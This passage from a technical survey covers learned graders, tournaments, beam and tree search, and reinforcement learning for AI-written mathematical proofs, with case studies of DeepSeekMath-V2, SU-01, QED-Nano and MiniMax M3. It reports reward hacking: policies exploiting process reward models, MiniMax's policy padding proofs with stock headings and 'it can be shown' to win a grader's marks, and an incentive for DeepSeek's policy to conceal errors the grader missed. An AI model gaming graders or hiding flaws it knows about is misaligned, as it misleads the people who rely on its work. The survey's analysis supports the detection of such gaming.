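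A fixed computation budget must also be split between writing solutions and grading them. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) compared two generative graders built on the same 8-billion-parameter model. One was trained on GPT-4o's analyses of solutions, while the other was only given two examples in its instructions. On MATH, the trained grader matched the other's accuracy with up to 16 times less computation and also reached a higher accuracy.

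### Tournaments

A grader can also compare two solutions and choose the better one. In a knockout tournament, the winner of each comparison advances, so $N$ solutions need $N-1$ comparisons. Comparing every pair takes $N(N-1)/2$ comparisons, or 28 for eight solutions. A Swiss tournament keeps every solution and pairs those with similar results in each round.

Dekoninck and colleagues tested knockout and Swiss tournaments against ordinary scoring. For each problem from a set of hard competitions, o4-mini wrote eight proofs and chose one, and people judged whether the chosen proof was correct. The judges didn't see o4-mini's lists of possible flaws in this test, so the lists couldn't sway them towards its choices. A single proof was correct 26% of the time. Choosing by score raised this to 36%, and choosing by ranking to 47%.

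On the 60 problems where people had marked all eight proofs, ranking beat both pass-or-fail verdicts and marks out of 7 by about 10 points. Selecting by score stopped improving after about five proofs, while ranking was still improving at eight. The Swiss tournament beat the knockout by only 3 points, or about two problems. On a set of 134 problems, it improved accuracy by 17 points.

Ties probably explain part of this advantage. If o4-mini accepts four of the eight proofs, its verdicts don't distinguish between the four, but comparing two of them still yields a preference. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) add in *V1* that a model scoring one solution at a time has no reference point, so it often gives high scores to plausible wrong solutions. They had models rate solutions from 1 to 10, either one at a time or in pairs, on programming and mathematics problems with checkable answers. Rating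 in pairs improved the final choice by up to 10%.

Their ranking gives more weight to clear wins. A comparison with ratings $r_i$ and $r_j$ has weight $|r_i-r_j|/9$, with a small minimum for near ties. If a solution wins one comparison by 9 to 3 and loses another by 6 to 7, the weights are 0.67 and 0.11, and its win rate is 86% instead of the unweighted 50%. After every solution has had a few comparisons, the system uses its remaining comparisons on pairs with similar win rates, where another comparison is most informative.

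How well a knockout works depends on how the comparisons go wrong. Suppose a comparison between a correct and a wrong proof favours the correct one with probability $q$, independently each time. If a share $p_r$ of the proofs are correct after $r$ rounds, then

$$p_{r+1}=p_r^2+2p_r(1-p_r)\,q,$$

because a correct proof advances from every match between two correct proofs and from a share $q$ of the mixed matches. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) reports 87.9% for $q$ when several verifiers voted on each comparison. The table uses that figure and starts with 5% of proofs correct. The last column adds a small defect in the grader: 1% of proofs are wrong but so persuasive that they beat every ordinary opponent.

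| Proofs entered | Winner is correct, independent errors | Winner is correct, 1% of proofs persuasive but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 8 | 24% | 22% |
| 32 | 56% | 41% |
| 256 | 96% | 7% |

With independent errors, a large tournament almost always finds a correct proof, even though 95% of the proofs are wrong. The persuasive proofs hardly matter among eight entrants, but there is a 92% chance that at least one appears among 256. Results with real graders probably fall between the two columns. The test that produced the 87.9% had eight solutions per problem, and at least one of the eight was correct for 80% of problems. A knockout chose a correct solution for 70% of problems, and comparing every pair did so for 75.67%.

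Mahdavi and colleagues doubted that tournaments are generally better than scores, since Dekoninck and colleagues had found an advantage for tournaments in the Open Proof Corpus and Ma and colleagues had found the opposite. They tested a tournament that compared every pair of proofs against a score that averaged 32 separate judgements of each proof. Neither method was consistently better across two models and two sets of problems. Averaging may partly explain why this differs from the Open Proof Corpus result, because it removes many of the ties that make single scores less effective. Using more than 32 judgements per proof did not improve the results further, nor did adding a reference proof or marking scheme. One of the two sets had only 29 problems, so a single problem changed the result by more than 3 percentage points.

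For large numbers of proofs, Mahdavi and colleagues combined the two methods. GPT-OSS-120B wrote 256 proofs, a knockout reduced them to 16, and the model then judged each remaining proof 32 times. This took 240 comparisons and 512 judgements. Judging all 256 proofs 32 times each would have taken 8,192 calls to the model, and comparing every pair would have taken 32,640.

Combining tournaments with repeated judging matched or beat tournaments alone on problems with numerical answers. With suitable settings, it solved every problem in the 2025 AIME, an American competition, in all eight runs. The evidence on proofs is much thinner. On one USAMO problem at the limit of the model's ability, the combined method chose a correct proof half the time, while the baseline never did. Repeated judging can correct a tournament only if the two methods err on different proofs, because a flawed proof that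 the grader favours under both methods will still win.

### Rejecting a proof on one objection

Selection returns a candidate even when all of them are wrong. In the 29-problem set, only 14 problems had a correct proof among their 16 candidates, so even perfect selection would have returned a wrong proof for the other 15. If the proofs must be sound, the system must also be able to reject the selected proof.

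Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, check a proof several times and reject it if any check reports an error. They reason that most checks miss a subtle error, so a majority vote overrules a check that finds it. In their tests, majority voting hardly changed the results, while rejecting a proof after any reported error kept improving them as they added checks.

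Their best version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter. Every check sees the entire proof but concentrates on one part, and the process stops at the first reported error. With three levels, this takes at most seven checks. On 300 olympiad proofs marked by people, it changed GPT-5-mini's results as follows:

| Method | Correct proofs accepted | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 92.3% | 0.780 |
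| Progressive checks | 85.7% | 0.849 |

The balanced score, again the harmonic mean of the two rates, implies that the share of wrong proofs rejected rose from about two thirds to 84%. If one proof in twenty were correct, the share of accepted proofs that are correct would rise from 13% to 22%, which is still far too low for anyone to rely on an accepted proof.

Some of the proofs that human markers accepted and the models rejected may be flawed. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 such rejections by GPT-5-mini. They found critical errors that the markers had missed in ten of the proofs and minor errors in six, and judged the other four rejections unfounded. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller model, they judged 18 of 20 rejections unfounded. Rejecting a proof on one objection therefore suits strong graders much better than weak ones. The researchers were judging their own method, so an independent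 review would be more convincing.

They also used the checks to guide revision. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a proof, checked it and revised it in response to objections until it passed. On the six problems of the 2025 IMO, its score rose from 13 out of 42 for direct answers to 17 with twelve checks of the whole proof and 22 with progressive checks. Progressive checking used nearly eight times as many tokens as answering directly. These scores come from one set of proofs per method, and the gain was uneven, with one problem rising from 0 to 7 marks and another falling from 6 to 4.

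A developer can choose how strict to be by changing the number of checks. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) measures the whole range of trade-offs by requiring increasing numbers of runs to accept a proof. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) instead checks the objections. One component suggests possible errors, another votes 16 times on whether each is real, and the developer limits how many correct proofs the system may reject. For a given limit, checking a proof in smaller parts caught more wrong proofs, but the gains levelled off as the parts shrank. The method should help most with graders that raise unfounded objections, provided the votes don't repeat the same misunderstanding.

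### Beam search over steps

All the methods so far generate complete solutions before choosing among them. Beam search scores partial solutions, so it can abandon a bad start without generating the rest. With a budget of 16, for example, the policy generates 16 first steps, the PRM scores them, and the system keeps the best four. The policy then generates four next steps for each, and the process repeats until the solutions are complete.

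In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared beam search with choosing among complete solutions on MATH. They first tried a PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K, but its errors were easy to exploit, even with best-of-N. They suspect this was because the labelled solutions came from GPT-4, while theirs came from PaLM 2. They therefore trained a new PRM on Monte Carlo estimates from their own policy.

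Beam search clearly beat best-of-N with small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew to 256, and it often ended up behind. On easy problems, larger beam searches lowered accuracy. On moderately hard ones, beam search consistently helped, because the policy rarely found a correct solution without guidance. No method made much progress on the hardest fifth of the problems.

Snell and colleagues found signs that the search was exploiting the PRM. Some solutions ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, while others were only one or two steps long. Lookahead search continued each candidate for up to three more steps before scoring it, to better estimate its value. With the same amount of computation, it generally did worse than the other methods.

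Choosing the method by each problem's difficulty matched best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the computation. The system could estimate difficulty from the PRM's average score, without an answer key. However, the estimate used 2,048 samples per problem, which Snell and colleagues didn't count as part of the computation. They also chose final answers by weighted voting, which isn't possible with proofs.

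In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) studied why beam search falls behind. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution has the right answer. They guided the search with either an ORM applied to unfinished solutions or a PRM trained on the *Math-Shepherd* labels. The table shows the coverage of beam search minus that of plain sampling, in percentage points, for one 7-billion-parameter policy.

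| MATH problems | ORM, 1 solution | ORM, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, absent from training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Beam search was ahead in every row with one finished solution but behind in every row with 32. The losses were mostly larger on harder problems, and the ORM also lost more on a level that its training had left out. In searches guided by the ORM, between 77% and 89% of failures occurred because the scorer discarded every path that could still have led to the right answer. This risk compounds, so a search with a 95% chance of keeping a good path at each step has only a 21% chance of still having one after thirty steps.

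Coverage overstates how well plain sampling would work in practice, because without an answer key the system still has to find the right solution among the 32. A fairer test for proofs would give both methods the same final grader and the same amount of computation. But the comparison shows that a search can lose good solutions before final grading.

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, tried to predict when a wider search stops helping. They assume that one candidate in a pool of $n$ is correct, that its quality exceeds the others' by $\Delta$, and that every score has independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The largest useful pool is then

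$$\hat n = 1+\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which gives 3 candidates when the gap equals the noise, 8 when it is twice as large and 91 when it is three times as large. Beyond this size, they expect the best score among the wrong candidates to exceed the correct candidate's.

The formula correctly shows how much a better scorer helps, but it doesn't show where search becomes harmful, because independent normal noise doesn't make selection worse than chance. For example, when the gap is 2.33 times the noise, the formula's limit is 16 candidates. With that many, the correct candidate still has the highest score about 70% of the time, compared with 6% for a random pick.

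Their experiments are more useful than the formula. They ran the same beam search on 5,975 questions with two scorers, the *Math-Shepherd* PRM and perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model. With the PRM, keeping four paths raised the accuracy of three small policies by 3.4, 6.2 and 8.9 points. With perplexity, it left one policy's accuracy unchanged and lowered that of the other two by 5.4 and 3.9 points. They tested no beams wider than four, so these results don't show where the PRM would begin to fail.

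In one subject, the top two scores differed by less than 0.1 in 44% of the choices based on perplexity. A developer can check for such narrow margins without an answer key. Wide margins are less informative, because a scorer can also rate a wrong response well above the others.

Later results are mixed. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model with PRM-guided search was about as accurate as a 32-billion-parameter model on three sets of mathematics problems. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found that wider beams did not help models trained to reason at length, and that widths above two sharply lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B.

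### Monte Carlo estimates without an answer key

A search can also use a Monte Carlo estimate in place of a PRM's score. With an answer key, the average result of $n$ continuations approaches $V(s)$, the true chance of success from step $s$. Without one, the system has to replace each result with a reward model's score:

$$\hat V_R(s)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}R(y_i)\;\longrightarrow\;V(s)+b(s).$$

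Here $y_i$ is a completed solution and $b(s)$ is the average amount by which the reward model overrates solutions that continue from $s$. More continuations reduce the noise but leave $b(s)$ unchanged.

Suppose a search has to choose between step A, from which 50% of continuations succeed, and step B, from which 60% do. The reward model's scores are correct on average for B's continuations but 0.2 too high for A's. This could happen if A introduces a false lemma that makes every later argument short and smooth. As the search samples more continuations, the average scores approach 0.7 for A and 0.6 for B, so it chooses A. The table assumes that individual results and scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, and that their averages are approximately normally distributed.

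| Continuations per step | Chooses B with an answer key | Chooses B with the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 44% |
| 4 | 61% | 39% |
| 16 | 71% | 29% |
| 64 | 87% | 13% |
| 256 | 99% | 1% |

Here, the same computation makes the search with an answer key almost certain to be right and the search with a reward model almost certain to be wrong. If the reward model overrated both steps by 0.2, the choice would still be correct. The search goes wrong only when the reward model's biases on the two steps differ by more than the steps' true values do, which is most likely when the steps are of similar quality.

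The squared error of each estimate is on average $b(s)^2+\sigma^2/n$. For step A, with $\sigma=0.5$, the bias contributes more to this error than the noise does once there are at least seven continuations. Beyond that point, a developer would gain more from improving the reward model than from adding continuations. As with the shared errors of an ensemble, agreement among the scores doesn't reveal the bias, so an expert has to read some of the completed proofs.

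### Tree search

Beam search never returns to a step it has discarded. Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo, keeps every step it has tried in a tree and repeatedly chooses which branch to explore next. In each round, the search follows promising steps down the tree, adds a new step, estimates its value, and uses the estimate to update the values of all the steps that led to it.

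*StepPRM-RTL* (2026) applies this method to hardware design, with a PRM supplying the values. Each unfinished design has a count of visits and a running value estimate, and the policy supplies a prior probability for each possible next step. A common rule for choosing the next step $a$ is to maximise

$$Q(a)+c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)},$$

where $Q(a)$ is the average value found so far, $P(a)$ the prior probability, $N(a)$ the number of visits to this step and $N$ the total for all the alternatives. The second term favours steps that the search has rarely tried, and $c$ sets how strongly.

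This rule protects against early bad luck but not against bias. Suppose again that steps A and B have estimates of 0.7 and 0.6, with equal prior probabilities and $c=1$. After 12 visits to A and 4 to B, A's total is 0.85 and B's is 1.0, so the search tries B next. But the bonus shrinks as visits accumulate, and after 1,000 visits, about 870 will have gone to A, the worse step.

The strongest results tend to come from problems with an answer key. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* uses tree search to produce training labels rather than solutions, relying on known answers throughout. The search stores earlier continuations in a tree and prioritises those that went wrong after a promising start, because they are likely to contain an instructive mistake. It produced over 1.5 million step labels. Weighted voting with a process reward model trained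 on these labels raised Gemini Pro's accuracy on MATH-500 from 51% to 69.4%.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-R1* that they had tried both PRMs and tree search while developing the model and abandoned both. They said that PRMs are difficult to use because it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. They also found that training against a PRM inevitably led to reward hacking, and that retraining the PRM to keep up complicated the process.

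Tree search failed for different reasons. A position in Go has at most 361 possible moves, but a language model can continue a text in practically unlimited ways. Guo and colleagues limited the number of continuations at each point, which risked confining the search to poor solutions. The search also needed a model to estimate the value of each unfinished solution, and they found this model hard to train. AlphaGo had improved by repeatedly learning from its own searches, but they couldn't reproduce that cycle without good value estimates.

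Later work answers some of these objections in particular settings. *StepPRM-RTL* has a natural way to define steps because hardware code consists of separate operations and statements. *DeepSearch* (2025) brought tree search back into the training of reasoning models, but on problems whose answers a program can check. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyses a search in which the reward model scores only completed solutions, while the policy's probabilities guide the unfinished ones. This search needs no PRM, but the policy's probabilities can be a poor guide to whether its reasoning is sound.

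None of these answers provides reliable values for the unfinished steps of an ordinary written proof. Recent systems that write proofs have mostly avoided the problem by searching over complete proofs, as Huang and colleagues did and as *DeepSeekMath-V2* does on a much larger scale. A complete proof is easier to judge than a fragment because a grader can check whether the argument reaches its conclusion instead of guessing where it is going.

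## Models trained against a learned grader

Training a policy against a grader is riskier than using the grader to choose among finished proofs, because the policy gets thousands of chances to learn what the grader overrates. Several developers have published accounts of training runs on written proofs. Each run used a different model, set of problems and grader, so the accounts are more like case studies than controlled experiments.

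### Grading the grader's criticisms

DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2 in November 2025. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, an online forum for competition mathematics. They favoured olympiad and team-selection problems from after 2010 that required a proof. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote the proofs and revised them over several rounds, because its first attempts tended to be short and full of errors. Experts then scored a random sample of the proofs 0, 0.5 or 1.

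Under the marking rules, a proof that relies on a published result gets full marks only if it also proves that result. This stops a policy from inventing a convenient theorem, but most research papers would not meet the requirement, because they cite published results without proving them.

The grader's reward, $1-|s'-s|$, compared only its mark $s'$ with the expert's mark $s$, so the grader could invent faults at no cost. To close this loophole, the developers had experts mark a set of the grader's analyses by whether the reported faults existed and justified the mark. They used these marks to train a second grader, which they call a meta-verifier. Its score $R_{\text{meta}}$ then became part of the first grader's reward:

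$$R=\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\times R_{\text{meta}}.$$

Because the two terms are multiplied, a correct mark with an invented fault now earns little or nothing.

On held-out proofs, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the marks stayed the same. The second grader measured this quality, and the first grader had been trained to score well with it, so some of the rise may reflect skill at getting high scores from that particular grader. Experts' marks for analyses from before and after the change would be better evidence. Kong and colleagues gave their second grader an expert's analysis for comparison. DeepSeek's second grader had only the problem, the proof and the analysis it was grading, which made its task harder but allowed it to be used on proofs that no expert has read.

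### Rewarding honest self-assessment

DeepSeek then trained a policy on the grader's marks. When the developers asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the grader easily found errors. They therefore made honest self-assessment part of the reward. If the grader gives the proof a mark of $s$ and the policy gives itself $s'$, the reward is

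$$R=0.76\,s+0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)R_{\text{meta}},$$

provided that the response has the required format. $R_{\text{meta}}$ is now the quality of the policy's self-assessment. The formula gives these rewards if the self-assessment gets full marks for quality wherever it agrees with the grader:

| Proof | Grader's mark | Policy's own mark | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Minor gap, admitted | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
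| Fatal error, admitted | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatal error, denied | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fatal error the grader missed, admitted | 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Fatal error the grader missed, denied | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The first four rows give the intended incentives: admitting an error earns more than denying it, and fixing it earns more still. The last two rows show the weakness of rewarding the policy for agreeing with the grader. If the policy notices an error that the grader has missed, it earns more by not reporting it. The policy's instructions include the warning "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!", but this is true only of errors that the grader finds.

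### Replacing the experts' labels

As the policy improved, its errors became subtler and took experts longer to find. The developers therefore automated the labelling, because they believed that checking a reported fault is easier than finding one. The grader analyses each proof many times, and the second grader checks every analysis that reports a fault. A majority vote decides whether the fault is real. If enough of the analyses with the lowest mark pass this check, the proof gets that mark. If the check confirms no faults, the proof gets 1. The developers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts.

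If every analysis misses an error, the proof gets a mark of 1, and the next grader learns to accept the flawed proof. The policy and grader are also likely to miss some of the same errors, because the policy started each round from the grader's parameters, and later graders started from a model that combined proving and grading skills.

In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels completely replaced human ones. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels agreed well with experts in quality checks, but they give no figure. An agreement rate for proofs labelled 1 would be particularly useful, because the grader learns what to accept from those labels.

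### Search, and who marked the results

For the hardest problems, the trained policy wrote 64 proofs and analysed each of them 64 times. In every round, the system took the 64 proofs with the highest average marks and paired each with eight of its analyses, preferring those that reported faults. The policy wrote a revised proof for each pair, or 512 per round. The search ended after 16 rounds, or earlier if a proof passed all 64 of its analyses. A full 16-round search produces 8,192 revised proofs for one problem, and over half a million analyses if each new proof also gets 64.

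If each check had even a 1% chance of raising a false objection, nearly half of all sound proofs would fail at least one of 64 checks. The proofs of all the problems that the system fully solved passed all 64, so either false objections to at least some sound proofs must have been rare, or the search must have produced many sound proofs to choose from.

| Test | Method | Marked by |
|---|---|---|
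| 91 in-house problems | Single attempts | DeepSeek's grader |
| 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist | Repeated revision | DeepSeek's grader |
| IMO 2025, CMO 2024 (China's national olympiad) and Putnam 2024 | Full search | Human experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 olympiad-style problems | Full search | DeepSeek's own experts |

Experts marked the system's proofs from three competitions. It solved five of the six IMO problems, and it solved four of the six CMO problems with partial credit on another. Both results were enough for a gold medal. It scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human score was 90. When it didn't fully solve a problem, it usually identified real faults in its own proof, which suggests that the self-assessment training worked at least partly.

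The results marked by DeepSeek's grader are weaker evidence. For example, DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the in-house problems in every area of mathematics they covered. But DeepSeekMath-V2 had been trained to satisfy an earlier version of that grader and the other models had not, so the comparison probably favours DeepSeekMath-V2.

### Two smaller models that reuse DeepSeek's work

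DeepSeek published DeepSeekMath-V2, and other developers soon used it as a grader or a teacher. In *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) used it to train SU-01, a 30-billion-parameter model. They first had SU-01 imitate 338,000 worked solutions and other examples by a DeepSeek model. They then trained it for 96 steps on problems with checkable answers, and for another 104 steps with DeepSeekMath-V2 mostly supplying the reward. The grader scored each complete solution 0 or 1, except in physics. Running the grader took 32 GPUs, compared with 64 for the training itself.

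Li and colleagues expected the policy to exploit weaknesses in the grader, so before grading they replaced any response that contained stray formatting markers or severe repetition with a fixed fallback answer. This kind of filter stops malformed text from earning a reward, but it doesn't catch a fluent proof with a false lemma.

They measured the model after every stage:

| Stage | Olympiad problems with short answers | IMO-ProofBench, basic | IMO-ProofBench, advanced |
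|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 69.2% | 33.8% | 6.2% |
| After imitation | 59.8% | 57.6% | 14.8% |
| After rewards for right answers | 77.2% | 76.7% | 25.2% |
| After rewards for proofs | 77.5% | 77.1% | 38.1% |
| With search | – | 91.0% | 49.5% |

Rewarding correct answers raised the proof scores by 19 percentage points on the basic problems and 10 on the advanced ones, so much of the improvement in proof-writing came before the learned grader was used in the reward. The stage with proof rewards left the basic score almost unchanged but added 13 percentage points on the advanced problems. With 30 advanced problems worth seven marks each, that is about 27 marks, or roughly four complete proofs.

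The gain may not come from the grader alone. In the same stage, the developers added 16,287 problems without checkable answers, had the model repair its own failed proofs, and replayed rare successes on hard problems. The model also trained for longer.

Human experts gave SU-01 35 out of 42 on both the 2025 IMO and the 2026 USAMO when it used search. The USAMO score equalled the best among 340 human contestants. Only an automatic grader marked its single attempts, which scored 21 on the IMO and 15 on the USAMO. In each search, SU-01 wrote, checked and revised proofs for up to ten runs of 30 cycles, and it accepted a proof that passed five checks in a row.

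In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 4 billion parameters. It first imitated proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, then learned from marks given by GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model. For each problem, this grader followed a rubric written by Gemini 3 Pro. Qu and colleagues had compared graders by how far each proof's mark was above or below the average for the same problem, which is what GRPO uses for training, and found that larger models or longer reasoning improved the marks very little.

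| Version of QED-Nano | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | Olympiad problems with short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.4% | 19.5% | 55.8% |
| After imitation | 39.5% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| After training against the grader | 40.0% | 44.9% | 67.5% |
| With search | 56.9% | 62.6% | 76.5% |

Training QED-Nano against the grader added 12 points on ProofBench but made no real difference on IMO-ProofBench. Gemini 3 Pro marked both sets of proofs. The results may differ because the training rubrics followed the method developed for ProofBench, so QED-Nano may have learned to write what such rubrics reward.

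The ten-point rise on problems with short answers is better evidence of improved reasoning, because writing that appeals to a grader doesn't change whether an answer is right. But the rise could also have come from the model learning to finish its attempts, even if its mathematics didn't improve. After imitation, its output was often rambling and hundreds of thousands of tokens long, and early in the later training about 60% of its attempts ran out of space.

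An experienced evaluator on the team read a sample of the proofs and found no clear evidence of reward hacking. The evaluator agreed with Gemini 3 Pro on most problems, though Gemini's marks were sometimes slightly higher. In the one large disagreement, the evaluator rejected a long calculation for an IMO geometry problem because it had an algebraic error and too many gaps. This checked Gemini, the grader used for testing, but the policy was trained on marks from GPT-OSS-20B. Gemini's marks might have revealed any exploitation of GPT-OSS-20B, but a flaw that both graders accept would still go undetected.

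QED-Nano also shows that strict proof standards can lower accuracy on problems with short answers. DeepSeek's search procedure raised the model's score on IMO-ProofBench from 40% to 54%, using 17 times as many tokens, but lowered its score on short-answer problems from 66.3% to 58.3%. The procedure rejected solutions that skipped details, and the more rigorous-looking replacements were less often correct. GPT-OSS-20B improved on the short-answer problems with the same procedure, so the harm depends on the model.

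The results for SU-01 and QED-Nano don't independently confirm DeepSeek's. QED-Nano was trained to imitate DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs. SU-01 was trained with DeepSeekMath-V2 as a grader, and also to imitate another DeepSeek model that had been trained with similar proof rewards. DeepSeek's expert marks have therefore influenced all three systems, which may share any mistaken standards in those marks.

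### Retraining the grader on current solutions

SU-01 and QED-Nano were trained with fixed graders and no penalty for drifting from the original policy, so their solutions could move far from those the graders had learned to mark. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training the grader on solutions from the policy it will mark.

The RLLM method has two stages. A language model first learns to judge solutions to problems where the correct verdict is known. It then compares several of the policy's solutions to the same problem, and its judgements become the policy's rewards. In the paper's tests, graders trained on the policy's own solutions gave better results than graders trained on other solutions and models only prompted to grade, including the larger GPT-OSS-120B. RLLM also outperformed conventional reward models and rule-based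 answer checking across mathematics, physics and instruction-following.

Many of the test problems have correct answers that are hard to check by rule, such as matrices or piecewise functions. Aggarwal and colleagues excluded proofs from their benchmark. Their results support retraining the grader on current solutions, as DeepSeek also did, but applying the method to proofs would require another source of verdicts, probably experts.

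### How a policy exploited a single grader

The Chinese company MiniMax has published an unusually detailed account of a run that went wrong. While developing its M2 series, it trained a policy to write proofs against a single grader with a rubric. According to Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MaxProof*, the training metrics looked healthy for several hundred iterations. The policy's style, however, was changing, as a company blog post, MiniMax's *MaxProof*, documents:

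| Measure | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the proof in characters | 3,500 | 10,000 |
| Proofs that open with "We are given" | 10% | 90% |
| High training score but low independent score | 2.9% | 8.0% |

The last row gives the share of all proofs that scored at least 0.7 with the training grader and at most 0.3 with an independent scorer. By the end, 70–80% of proofs had fixed headings such as "Verification", whether or not these suited the problem. The policy wrote phrases like "it can be shown" at difficult points, and the grader accepted them because the surrounding text contained what the rubric required.

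Chen and colleagues also had a second judge, apparently another language model, mark 30 proofs with perfect scores from steps 200 to 250. It marked 17% correct, 50% partly correct and 33% wrong. One problem could not be solved as written because it referred to a picture of a tile, and the picture was missing from the text. The policy assumed the tile was square because that gave the two parts of the question tidy, different answers, and the training grader gave the proof full marks. The developers of QED-Nano had removed problems with images.

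The second judge wasn't reliable either. Chen and colleagues describe four of its verdicts in detail, and two of them rest on false mathematics. One concerns a problem from the 2010 IMO about moving coins between six boxes. The policy correctly answered that a certain position can be reached, but didn't prove it. The judge marked the answer wrong on the grounds that a weighted sum of the coins never changes modulo 2011. But a single move can change the sum by 3, since taking a coin from the first box lowers it by 1 and putting two coins into the second raises it by 4.

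The other problem concerns numbers that can't be written as $(x^2-1)/(y^2-1)$ with whole numbers $x$ and $y$ greater than 1. The policy claimed, without a real argument, that no odd square from 9 upwards can be written this way. The judge objected that $9=(5^2-1)/(2^2-1)$, but the right-hand side equals 8, and 9 in fact can't be written this way. The policy's claim is still false, for example because $225=(26^2-1)/(2^2-1)$, but the judge didn't find that counterexample.

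Both proofs deserved low marks, so the judge's scores were roughly right, but the reasons it gave were made up. DeepSeek had trained its second grader to detect this fault. The 17% figure is therefore uncertain. There is no doubt about the changes in length and wording, which can be measured by counting, but they don't show by themselves that the proofs got worse.

### What replaced the single grader

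For its next series, M3, MiniMax built a grader designed to accept as few flawed proofs as possible, even at the cost of rejecting sound ones. A flawed proof that scores highly teaches the policy to write more like it, while rejecting a sound proof usually wastes only one attempt. The new grader worked in four steps:

1. Simple rules gave zero to empty, repetitive or overlong responses.
2. A language model rewrote the remaining proofs in a uniform style, removing stock openings and headings.
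3. Three judges marked each proof, two with a rubric and one without, using more than one underlying model.
4. The lowest of the three marks became the reward.

Taking the lowest mark still lets through any error that all three judges miss. The rewriting step is also risky, because a capable model may repair a gap while changing the style. MiniMax describes a similar problem in its later search, where the grader had to separate what was written in the proof from what it had worked out itself. MiniMax reports that instructing the grader to do this brought some of the largest gains.

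MiniMax's own models were not yet good enough at checking proofs, so it used outside models as judges, which noticeably slowed training. It then used the judges' verdicts to train M3 to find errors, giving 70% of the reward for describing the right errors and 30% for the overall verdict. It also trained M3 to repair flawed proofs. Chen and colleagues say they kept only repairs in which the grader found no errors, while MiniMax says repairs with minor gaps also counted.

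The final model runs a much smaller search than DeepSeek's. It writes 32 proofs, checks each four times and keeps the lowest mark. It then runs up to ten rounds of revision. In each round it picks four promising proofs and writes two new versions of each, one with a local repair and one with a fresh approach. That makes at most 112 proofs. The search stops early once two proofs have full marks, since a single perfect score may be a mistake. A knockout among the best four proofs decides which one to submit.

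Search raised M3's score from 27 to 35 on the 2025 IMO and from 26 to 36 on the 2026 USAMO. Experts reviewed the submitted proofs and agreed that every proof with full marks was complete and correct. On one USAMO problem, the knockout selected a proof worth 2 marks over one worth 6, apparently because of the weaker proof's style. The experts also found that M3 often relied on exhaustive case-by-case arguments, even for fairly routine problems. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the strict reward, which favours the arguments that are easiest to defend.

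### OpenAI's 2025 system

OpenAI has said much less about the model that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO. It called the model a "general-purpose reasoning LLM" in its announcement, which *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) cites. Alexander Wei, one of the developers, wrote in July 2025 that the model solved five of the six problems for 35 points. It worked in ordinary language under the contest's time limits, without tools or internet access. Three former IMO medallists marked each proof independently and then agreed on the scores.

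Wei credited advances in general-purpose reinforcement learning and in using more computation at test time, and said that proofs require going beyond clear-cut, checkable rewards. Wei did not explain in the announcement what supplied the reward instead, so it is good evidence that a language model could write such proofs in 2025 but weak evidence about learned graders.

### Missing comparisons

An ablation repeats a training run with one part removed to measure how much that part contributed. Ablations take a lot of compute for a large model, and none of these reports includes one for the main parts of its grading system. The gains may therefore come from something else that changed at the same time.

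| System | Changes that occurred together | Comparison that would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Second grader, reward for self-assessment, automatic labels | Leave out one at a time and have experts mark the policy's proofs |
| SU-01 | Learned grader, new problems, repair tasks, replay, more training | Train as long on right answers alone, with the same repair tasks and replay |
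| QED-Nano | Rewards for better proofs, learning to finish within the limit | Reward finishing alone, regardless of quality |
| MiniMax M3 | New model, four-step grader | Train M3 against the old single grader |

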